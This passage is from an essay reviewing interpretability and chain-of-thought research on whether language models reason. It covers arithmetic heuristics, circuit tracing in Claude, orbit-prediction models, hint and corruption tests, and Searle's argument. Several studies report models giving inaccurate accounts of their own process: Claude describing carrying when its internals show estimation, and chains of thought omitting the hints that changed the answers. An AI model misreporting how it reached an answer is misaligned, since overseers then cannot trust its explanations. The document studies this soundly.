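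Within these components, only about 200 neurons (the network's simple arithmetic units) per layer, roughly 1.5%, were necessary. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron was active and found recognisable patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a feature of one number, such as whether the first was even. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a pattern. For 226 − 68, many neurons each added a little to the score of 158, and together they made it the most probable answer.

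They tested this account by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Using only the numbers in a problem, they could also identify which neurons its answer would depend on. In Pythia, switching off 25 of these neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

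Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than following an algorithm or memorising the answers. The evidence is strong, because the researchers identified the heuristics and showed that the answers depend on them.

Whether the rules are shallow is a separate question. A rule that places the result between 150 and 180 is useful, and it depends on both numbers in the problem. Its only flaw is imprecision, since it leaves 31 possible answers. If another rule established that the result ended in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would remain. The model could therefore get the right answer by combining rules that are each correct.

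The rules are also unreliable in practice. Some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their pattern. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, so a lack of relevant rules doesn't explain its errors. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

The more important weakness is that the rules don't extend to larger numbers. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to twelve-digit numbers, whereas the school method repeats the same step in every column. This is good evidence that these models lack a general procedure for arithmetic, at least when they answer in a single run. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that receive numbers one digit at a time might work differently. A model that receives 226 as a single token has no separate digits to carry between.

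### Tracing two steps

To complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably think of Texas and then of its capital, Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have learned that "Austin" often appears in texts about Dallas and capitals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called *circuit tracing* to investigate which of these happens in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

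A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the activity of the original but uses 30 million units called *features*, which more often correspond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they worked out which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the answer. They dropped the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, shows the steps that lead to the answer.

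In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Dallas also had a more direct connection to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare Claude to name a capital, it continued with something that wasn't a capital. In the most informative test, they replaced the Texas features with the California features that were active for a similar question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

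A learned association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. The second step must take whichever state it receives and find that state's capital. A critic could still call each step an association, because Claude had to learn that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But people have to learn these facts too, and the reasoning lies in using the first fact to work out which other fact is relevant.

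Another of their examples bears on Floridi and colleagues' argument that language models don't weigh explanations. The researchers described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and signs of liver trouble, and asked Claude which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active, and features for gallbladder disease were active more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

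So Claude represented two possible explanations and chose its question based on the better-supported one. This is close to what Floridi and colleagues say such models don't do. But this was a textbook case. In another example, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing the diagnoses or just suggesting a common question about the heart.

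### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, the model runs two processes in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, using features that represent roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60" and lead to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The model combines the two results and answers 95.

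This works because only one number near 92 ends in 5. The closest candidates are 85, 95 and 105, which are 7, 3 and 13 away from the estimate. In general, let $s$ be the true sum and $\hat{s}$ the estimate. If the last digit is right, the nearest number with that last digit is the true sum whenever

$$|s - \hat{s}| < 5$$

because every other candidate is at least ten away from $s$ and so more than five away from $\hat{s}$. The last digit comes from a rule that always holds, and the estimate depends on both numbers. By the definition above, this isn't a shallow trick. It is a legitimate way to add two-digit numbers, as long as the estimate is good enough.

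The method would become impractical for long numbers. Even with two twenty-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be within five of the right answer, so nearly all the work would be in making the estimate. Carrying avoids this because each step involves at most two digits and a carry. The complaint that Claude lacks a general method for addition in a single run may therefore be correct, although the complaint that it relies on irrelevant features is wrong.

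The two methods should also produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, which is ten too low. A system that estimated 89 and correctly found that the answer ends in 5 would also get 85, so this error wouldn't show which method was used. But 31 + 62 = 93 involves no carrying. A system that estimated 99 and correctly found that the answer ends in 3 would get 103. Frequent errors of this kind would suggest estimation, and researchers could look for them without looking inside the model.

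People don't always use the school method for mental arithmetic either. A shopper may notice that 36 and 59 come to a bit under 100 and that the pence must end in 5. Others round 59 up to 60 and subtract one at the end. Lindsey and colleagues note that many people, like Claude, have memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, but they think the rest of its strategy differs from the standard methods. To make the comparison, we would need to measure how people add in their heads, including how often they estimate. But it would be inconsistent to accept an estimate and a last digit as reasoning in a shopper and call the same steps mimicry in a model. A critic could point out that most people can switch to pencil and paper when the numbers get longer. Claude can write out the columns too. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, which isn't what the graph shows.

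The last-digit rule also works in very different contexts. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it ended at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" wouldn't explain these results, which are evidence of a procedure that applies whatever the numbers stand for, as Shea's account of reasoning requires.

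### Good predictions without the force law

A model can also predict very well without learning the law behind what it predicts. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. In the simulation, the force between a planet and its sun followed Newton's law:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

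Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

To find out whether the network had learned this law, the researchers studied its predictions rather than its internal activity. They trained it a little further to predict forces, gave it only a few true values, and looked at how it filled in the rest. A physicist who knows the law needs few examples to see that the numbers are forces, so a network that had learned the law should also need few.

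The network predicted the forces poorly. When a program searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A program much simpler than the network, given the true masses, positions and velocities, produced forces that fitted Newton's law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate heuristics for different tasks.

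This refutes the idea that accurate predictions always show a grasp of the underlying law. It doesn't show that the network's method for predicting orbits is shallow, because orbits can be predicted without calculating forces. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and someone could predict a planet's path by fitting an ellipse to its past positions.

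Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs of this method in transformers that they trained on simpler orbits. They varied how many past positions a transformer could use and then probed for the properties of the ellipse and for the force. A score of 1 in this table means that the probe could read the quantity perfectly:

| What the probe looked for | 100 past positions | 2 past positions |
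|---|---|---|
| Properties of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The result for two positions isn't very surprising. Two positions give the planet's velocity, and predicting the third also requires the upcoming change in velocity, which the force determines. Liu and colleagues only probed the networks and didn't intervene on them, so they haven't shown that either network uses these quantities.

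They consider only the force-based method true scientific understanding, although the networks given more past positions made better predictions. Whether fitting ellipses is shallow depends on the task. For one planet around one sun, the ellipse and the planet's progress along it determine where the planet will be, but they would no longer do so if another star passed close by. A critic who says that such a network only matches patterns should therefore specify whether it was supposed to predict orbits or to learn physics.

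Liu and colleagues also suggest a reason for the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. The failure may therefore come from how positions were encoded rather than from training on prediction.

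In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the orbits from five solar systems. Each orbit had 450 positions. They supplied the force values for 10 of these, without saying that they were forces, and asked for the rest. The answers were mostly poor. Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

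The researchers also tested models trained on Othello by giving them new tasks. The models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, and when they reconstructed a board incorrectly, the reconstruction often still had the right legal moves. This may be consistent with Li and colleagues' result, since an error rate of 1.7% already means about one wrong square per board. Training on Othello moves also helped with the new tasks. A transformer with this training correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The networks seem to have represented only part of the board, but enough for the task they had trained on.

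### Larger models in 2026

Most of these networks are small or several years old. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of much larger models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some experiments on the more capable Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations of words that a model is ready to say, even if it never says them.

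Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activity of one layer affects what the model goes on to write. For layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity of layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity of the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts, which removes effects that are specific to one context. Applied to the activity at any point, the lens gives a ranked list of the words that such activity tends to make the model say.

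In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in the copied text. This order fits squaring three and then subtracting two, and it is hard to explain if the model simply looked up the answer. However, the experiment read the model's activity without changing it, so it doesn't show that "seven" depended on "nine".

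Other experiments did intervene on the model's representations. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the representation of soccer with that of rugby, the model said "rugby" instead. They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part made up only 6–7% of a typical representation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

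More importantly for mimicry claims, when the researchers suppressed these readable representations, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning. The model also used some information without making it readable. For example, it could correctly continue a sentence with an adjective while the lens showed no trace of the word "adjective", which appeared only if the prompt asked for the part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between what people can deliberately think about and what their brains do automatically.

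If they are right, a single claim about how "the model" works is too coarse. A claim that it works automatically could be right about how it fluently continues a sentence and wrong about how it works out a two-step sum. The comparison with people doesn't show that the model is conscious, and the researchers take no position on whether it has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method that sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, agrees that the results don't establish whether Claude has experiences.

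### What the methods miss

Interpretability researchers tend to publish the cases they can explain. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. A claim about the model's mechanism could be false for the quarter they understood and true for much of the rest. Nikankin and colleagues also selected cases, since they used only problems the model got right to locate the important components.

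The tools also leave things out. The replacement model doesn't explain how *attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, selects what to move. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude finds the opposite of "small", the graph didn't show a crucial step that took place in attention. The Jacobian lens works best for concepts that have a one-token name, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. If a model used a concept that people have no word for, these methods could easily miss it.

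Interventions can mislead as well. To change Claude's answer, the researchers sometimes had to make features several times more active than normal, which may put the network in a state it never enters by itself. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, since other parts of the network may do the same job as the part that was changed. In the arithmetic models, each answer depended on several heuristics, so the models often stayed accurate when one was removed. The strongest evidence comes from interventions that produce a specific new answer the researchers predicted, such as "Sacramento", because random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce it.

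Results on small models only partly apply to large ones. Othello-GPT refutes the claim that no network trained on prediction can learn to track a situation, but it doesn't show that a chatbot tracks the situation in a legal dispute. The failure of a network trained only on orbits is weak evidence about a model trained on physics textbooks. The arithmetic results apply more broadly, since Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, but both date from 2024. The companies that make the leading closed models don't publish their weights, so outsiders can't repeat the most informative experiments on them.

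All these methods also work best when explaining a single token. If a reasoning model added two long numbers column by column in its chain of thought, each run of the network might involve only a simple rule. The general procedure would then be in the sequence of written steps, so a graph of one run wouldn't show it.

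## Whether the written steps of reasoning do any work

A model can carry out a general procedure through its written steps only if those steps affect the answer. They might not, just as a pupil can copy a neighbour's answer and then make up the working.

Some mimicry claims are about the written steps of reasoning, not the model as a whole. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask researchers to stop calling chains of thought "thinking". Gary Marcus, in Communications of the ACM, cites Kambhampati's work in saying that these chains don't always correspond to what the models do. This complaint could mean that the model would have given the same answer without the steps, that the steps help but not because of what they say, or that they help only on problems that closely resemble the training data. These are all claims about mechanism, but they need different experiments.

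### Deleting and corrupting the steps

The claim that the written steps don't affect the answer is the easiest to test, because researchers can change the steps and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using an Anthropic chatbot with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

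"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" describes a test that cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. Including the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions.

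In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's working and let it continue from there. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It had correctly calculated 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its working to 20%, the model got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. A model that ignored its written steps would have stayed with 7.2%, which was also slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was.

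The last two columns of this table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake:

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic problems | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
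| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Steps can change the answer without improving it. On the logic problems, the text changed many answers but accuracy hardly rose, and on the text-completion questions accuracy fell. In the test with mistakes, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the text, because it may have detected the mistake and corrected it. Cutting the text off avoids this problem.

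Lanham and colleagues also tested two explanations for why the written steps help when they do. The first was that the text only gives the network more runs before it has to answer. They replaced the steps with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain, and found no gain in accuracy. The second was that the exact wording carries a hidden code. They had a language model reword the steps without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed almost the same. The remaining explanation is that the content of the steps matters, at least for this model, although it had never trained on rows of dots and might have learned to use them with training.

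Larger models often relied on their steps less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than one with 175 billion. Larger models also relied on their steps less in addition problems, where the difficulty was varied by using between two and 16 numbers. Models of every size relied on their steps more when there were more numbers to add. So steps that don't affect the answer may just mean that the model can already answer the question in a single run. A person who knows that 6 × 7 is 42 but has to show some working will also write steps that don't affect the answer.

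### Easy questions and hard ones

Several studies from 2026 find the same pattern in newer models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared three ways to identify a model's answer before it finishes its chain of thought: probing the network's internal activity, interrupting the model and forcing it to answer, and asking a second model which answer the text so far pointed to. On general exam questions, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the second model couldn't identify the answer until later. The first model kept writing as if the question were still open, which the study calls performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three methods started out less accurate and improved gradually as the text grew.

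Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each possible answer at the end of every reasoning step. They found that reasoning models usually make several passing guesses and then settle on an answer, often within a single step and well before the text ends. The remaining steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping the models at that point shortened chains of thought by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

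Much of the text in a long chain may therefore have no effect on the answer, but this doesn't apply to the steps before the model settles on one. Some of the later steps may also be checks. Adding up a bill a second time doesn't change the total if the first attempt was right, but it would be strange to conclude that the first attempt did nothing.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupted the written steps and measured how often the models followed them across 28,584 continuations. On easy questions, the models mostly ignored the corrupted text and answered correctly. On hard ones, they followed it to a wrong answer. Within one collection of exam questions, the size of this effect differed sevenfold between subjects. Of the variation that the study's statistical model could explain, 98.8% was associated with the difficulty of the task and 0.8% with the kind of corruption. Difficulty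 is relative to the model, so a question can be hard for a weak model and easy for a strong one. Training for reasoning partly weakened the pattern in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

A model's wrong answers can be evidence that its reasoning works, because if a false step leads to a false conclusion, the model was using the step. *DyCon* (2026) reports that shorter reasoning does much less harm on easy problems, such as those in GSM8K, than on hard ones. Shojaee and colleagues found that long chains of thought helped on medium puzzles but not on the smallest ones. These findings agree with the proof that written steps enlarge the class of problems a transformer can solve.

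The claim that the written steps don't affect the answer is therefore often right about easy questions and about the later parts of long chains, but it is false of chains of thought in general.

### Planting a hint

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the prompt. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the method comes from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 built a bias into the examples in a prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The bias influenced the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models' chains of thought also sometimes omit what the answers depend on.

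A simpler hint is a sentence such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." Suppose a model answers C without this sentence and B with it. If the chain of thought gives reasons for B without mentioning the expert, it leaves out what changed the answer and is unfaithful by the usual test.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the hint test treats incomplete accounts as false ones. Every chain of thought is incomplete, because a few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a network. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. When models were allowed to write more, they mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

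Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can act through the written steps even when the text never mentions it. For example, the expert's opinion might lead the model to examine option B first, find some points in its favour and stop there. The text would omit the reason the model began with B, but the points it wrote down would still have led to the answer. They claim only that an unmentioned hint doesn't prove that a chain of thought is unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

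The hint test can also be too lenient, because a model can pass it by mentioning the expert in a chain of thought that doesn't affect its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step changed the likely outcome, and called a step consequential if it made a lasting difference of at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a hint, the model usually wrote at least one consequential step. With a hint, it usually wrote none, and even the steps that mentioned the hint made no difference.

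The hint test is a poor guide to how models reason without hints. A hint makes a question easy by supplying an answer, and on easy questions models tend to write steps that don't affect their answer. The same model may depend on its steps when it has to work out the answer itself.

### Mazes solved with the wrong working

Steps that help might still not mean what they appear to say. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. They used a standard search method called A\*, which keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

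$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to square $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of moves it would take to reach the goal from there if there were no walls. The search leaves a record, or trace, of every square it adds to its list and every square it finishes with. Such a trace is easy to check, unlike a chain of thought in English, because a program can replay it and find any illegal step.

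The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some learned to write the correct trace for a maze, followed by the path through it. For the others, each training maze came with the trace of an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path through the original maze. If the traces help because they record a search of the maze, swapping them should remove the benefit.

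| Trained on | Tested on | Solved, correct traces | Solved, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Mazes without loops | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Randomly placed walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like mazes | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A transformer trained on the paths alone solved only 10% of the mazes without loops. The swapped traces therefore helped a great deal, even though the transformers trained on them never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. As the researchers increased the share of swapped traces in the training data, accuracy fell and then rose again. They conclude that consistent text matters more than correct text.

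They don't know why irrelevant text helps. The network may use the extra runs to work on the maze internally while it writes out an unrelated search. Lanham and colleagues' model had the same opportunity with the rows of dots, but it hadn't been trained to use them.

After reinforcement learning, the transformer that had learned correct traces on mazes with random walls solved 89.1% of such mazes, up from 56.2%. But the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This drop is not very surprising, because the reinforcement learning rewarded only the path.

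Trace length was also a poor sign of how much work a maze needed. A transformer trained on mazes without loops solved only five of 100 grids that had nothing but open space between the start and the goal. In many cases it kept generating text until it reached its 32,000-token limit. People who take a long chain of thought as a sign of hard thinking could easily misread such output.

The experiment shows that text can improve answers without meaning what it seems to mean, but not that correct steps are useless to a model that has learned to write them. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths followed a trace with no errors. Valmeekam and colleagues say that this figure should be 100% if a valid trace reliably predicted a correct path, but a single error makes even a long trace invalid. Their evidence is stronger on mazes that needed longer searches than any in the training data.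 When the searches were slightly longer than in training, 35.0% of the paths from a transformer trained on 50,000 mazes were correct, and 61.7% of those followed a valid trace. In the group with the longest searches, the figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%. Dziri and colleagues had similarly found correct products after faulty steps in multiplication problems.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to chatbots. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after training an existing model, Qwen3 8B, on the mazes. In related work on question answering, models trained on wrong steps and right answers even did better than models trained on right steps. But in these experiments the researchers deliberately broke the connection between the steps and the problem. Most of the text that chatbots learn from preserves that connection, since people who write out a solution usually write steps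 that lead to the answer. When Lanham and colleagues put a false percentage into a chatbot's written steps, the chatbot used it in its calculation. Valmeekam and colleagues say only that intermediate text doesn't need a meaning people can interpret, not that it never has one.

### What the case against "thinking" denies

Kambhampati and colleagues base much of their position paper on the maze experiments. They say their main argument is about whether the written text leads to the solution in a way that one can follow logically, not whether models reason as people do, which is hard to pin down. They accept that the text improves answers but deny that readers can rely on it as an account of how the model reached them.

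One of their examples is the word "aha", which DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes in the middle of a solution. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no such internal state, and that its next run differs from the last only because the text now contains one more token. They are right about the next run, but it doesn't follow that the model has no such state. Something in the earlier text, such as a contradiction, might have changed the network's activity just before it wrote "aha". We would have to examine that activity to know whether the word marked a realisation or was only a habit of speech.

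There is evidence that the most useful reasoning text isn't always the most readable. R1-Zero, an earlier version of DeepSeek's R1, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. DeepSeek then trained it on carefully chosen English examples, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues its accuracy fell. In another study, people rated R1's long, wandering chains the hardest to interpret, but these chains were the most useful for training other models. Readable steps can also mislead people. In an experiment where participants couldn't check the solutions themselves, those who saw the steps or a summary of them accepted more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer.

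As an alternative to "thinking", Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely:

$$P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA),\, T)\big) > P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T),\, T)\big)$$

$T$ is the task, $PA$ is the added text, and $\text{Sol}$ means that the model's output solves the task. The added text can be anything that makes a solution more likely, even a string of characters that means nothing to people. Its proponents call this idea speculative, and it is compatible with the view they oppose, because a useful intermediate result also fits the formula. Writing 17 × 20 = 340 makes a correct answer to 17 × 24 more likely because it is true and relevant. The formula doesn't distinguish a chain of thought that helps in this way from one that helps without meaning anything.

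### The "mirage" study

The remaining complaint is that written steps help only on problems close to the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models applied two operations to strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. Each problem named the operations to apply, and the model wrote the string after each step.

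The models solved every problem that used a combination of operations from their training data, but only 0.01% of problems that used a new combination of two familiar operations. For example, some models were trained on every combination except shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet twice. Shifting ABCD gives NOPQ, and shifting NOPQ the same way gives ABCD again. The models got the first string right but almost never the second. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models followed the most similar combination in their training data, which would turn NOPQ into OPQN.

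Other models learned only to shift each letter along the alphabet and then move the first letter to the end. When the researchers asked for these operations in the opposite order, the models always wrote the wrong intermediate string but still reached the right answer. This is possible because the order doesn't affect the result. ABCD becomes OPQN by way of either NOPQ or BCDA. Zhao and colleagues take the wrong intermediate string as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful, but the written steps may accurately record what the models did. The models apparently applied the operations in the order they had learned instead of the order in the question.

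After training on strings of four letters, the models also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Changing the question's format also hurt performance, especially when the researchers inserted a meaningless token.

Some of these tests are unfair to any reasoner. The hardest version used an operation that had never occurred in training. A model trained only on these exercises can't know what the name of a new operation means, and neither could a person. The test with a new combination of familiar operations is fair, and the failure there is good evidence that these models hadn't learned the operations as separate, reusable steps. But they quickly learned to solve the new kind of problem when it made up only 0.015% of further training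 data.

Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training problems, and $B$ is the largest possible error. $\Delta$ measures how much the two sets of problems differ, from 0 to 1. The inequality, which holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, sets a ceiling on the expected test error. The ceiling rises with $\Delta$, but the error doesn't have to. If a machine learns addition from three-digit numbers and is tested on four-digit ones, no problem occurs in both sets, so $\Delta = 1$. The ceiling is then at least $2B$, twice the largest possible error, so it doesn't constrain the error. A machine that had learned to carry would still make no errors, so the theorem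 is compatible with models failing on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict that they will.

One objection is that these models are too small to tell us much about chatbots. Those trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues reply that size made little difference, and that two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, showed similar trends after further training on the letter problems. This partly answers the objection, but the variety of the training data probably matters more than size. Training on only three combinations of two operations gives a model little basis for learning that they combine freely. A chatbot's training data includes people combining operations in countless ways, and a short course of letter exercises may teach it narrow habits for those exercises without revealing much about its other abilities.

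Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows what the leading commercial models trained on, so it is hard to measure how far a question is from their training data. This makes the claim difficult to test on the models people most want to apply it to. If a model solves an unfamiliar problem, a defender of the claim can always say that something similar must have been in the training data, unless they specified beforehand which problems are too far from that data for the written steps to help.

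### Reporting a process and having one

Marcus says that chains of thought don't always match what models do. In the same article, he quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, who says that, based on what they observed in the models' "thoughts", the process "is not logical and intelligent". Mirzadeh is treating the text as a report of the process. If that report is unreliable, then the text is weak evidence about the process, whether it is confused or tidy. A critic can't make both points without explaining when the text is reliable.

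People also give false accounts of how they reached a conclusion, often sincerely, which psychologists call *confabulation*. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson to make the point that people's later explanations may reveal little about how they thought. A shopper who adds 36 and 59 by estimating might say afterwards that they carried the one, because that is how they learned to describe addition. Their account would be false, but they would still have worked out the sum. Claude gave the same false account when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, but their evidence from inside the network showed that it had used a procedure that works.

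The comparison with human confabulation is limited. We have plenty of other reasons to think that people can reason, so one person's false account of their reasoning hardly affects that conclusion. Whether models reason is in dispute, and a model's false account doesn't settle it. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as interventions on the network.

A chain of thought also differs from an explanation given afterwards because the model generates it before the answer and then uses it as input. Kempt and Lavie describe the text as a scaffold for further reasoning. Written working can serve this purpose without reporting anything. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 might write down 340 and 68, then add them to get 408. They haven't described how they multiplied 17 by 20, and may not know, but the written numbers are part of how they got the answer. If a neighbour changed the 68 to 58,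 they would get 398.

A critic who shows that a chain of thought misreports how a model reached its answer has refuted the idea that the text reliably describes the process. To show that the model didn't reason, the critic must also establish what produced the answer instead. Hint tests provide some evidence of this when the model changes its answer to match the expert's answer in the hint, but only for the questions that came with a hint.

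## Claims that compare reasoning to a simulated storm

Some people would deny that a model reasons even if researchers traced every step behind its answer and found each one sound. They say that a computer only simulates reasoning, and that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. This is the *wetness intuition*. Someone who states it openly is making a substrate claim, which others can dispute. The intuition causes more confusion when it is an unstated assumption behind a sentence that sounds like a report of test results.

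### Searle's argument and the premise it needs

The comparison goes back at least to 1980, when Searle wrote in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would suppose that a simulation of understanding understood anything. He thought that people who suppose this confuse simulating a thing with duplicating it, and that the mistake is the same for pain, love and cognition.

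Applied to reasoning, the argument has three steps:

1. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, because it lacks the physical causes of wetness.
2. Reasoning, like wetness, depends on physical causes that a program lacks.
3. So a program that simulates reasoning doesn't reason.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, so whether the argument succeeds depends on step 2. The storm example doesn't support that step, because it shows only that some things depend on physical causes that a simulation lacks, not that reasoning is one of them.

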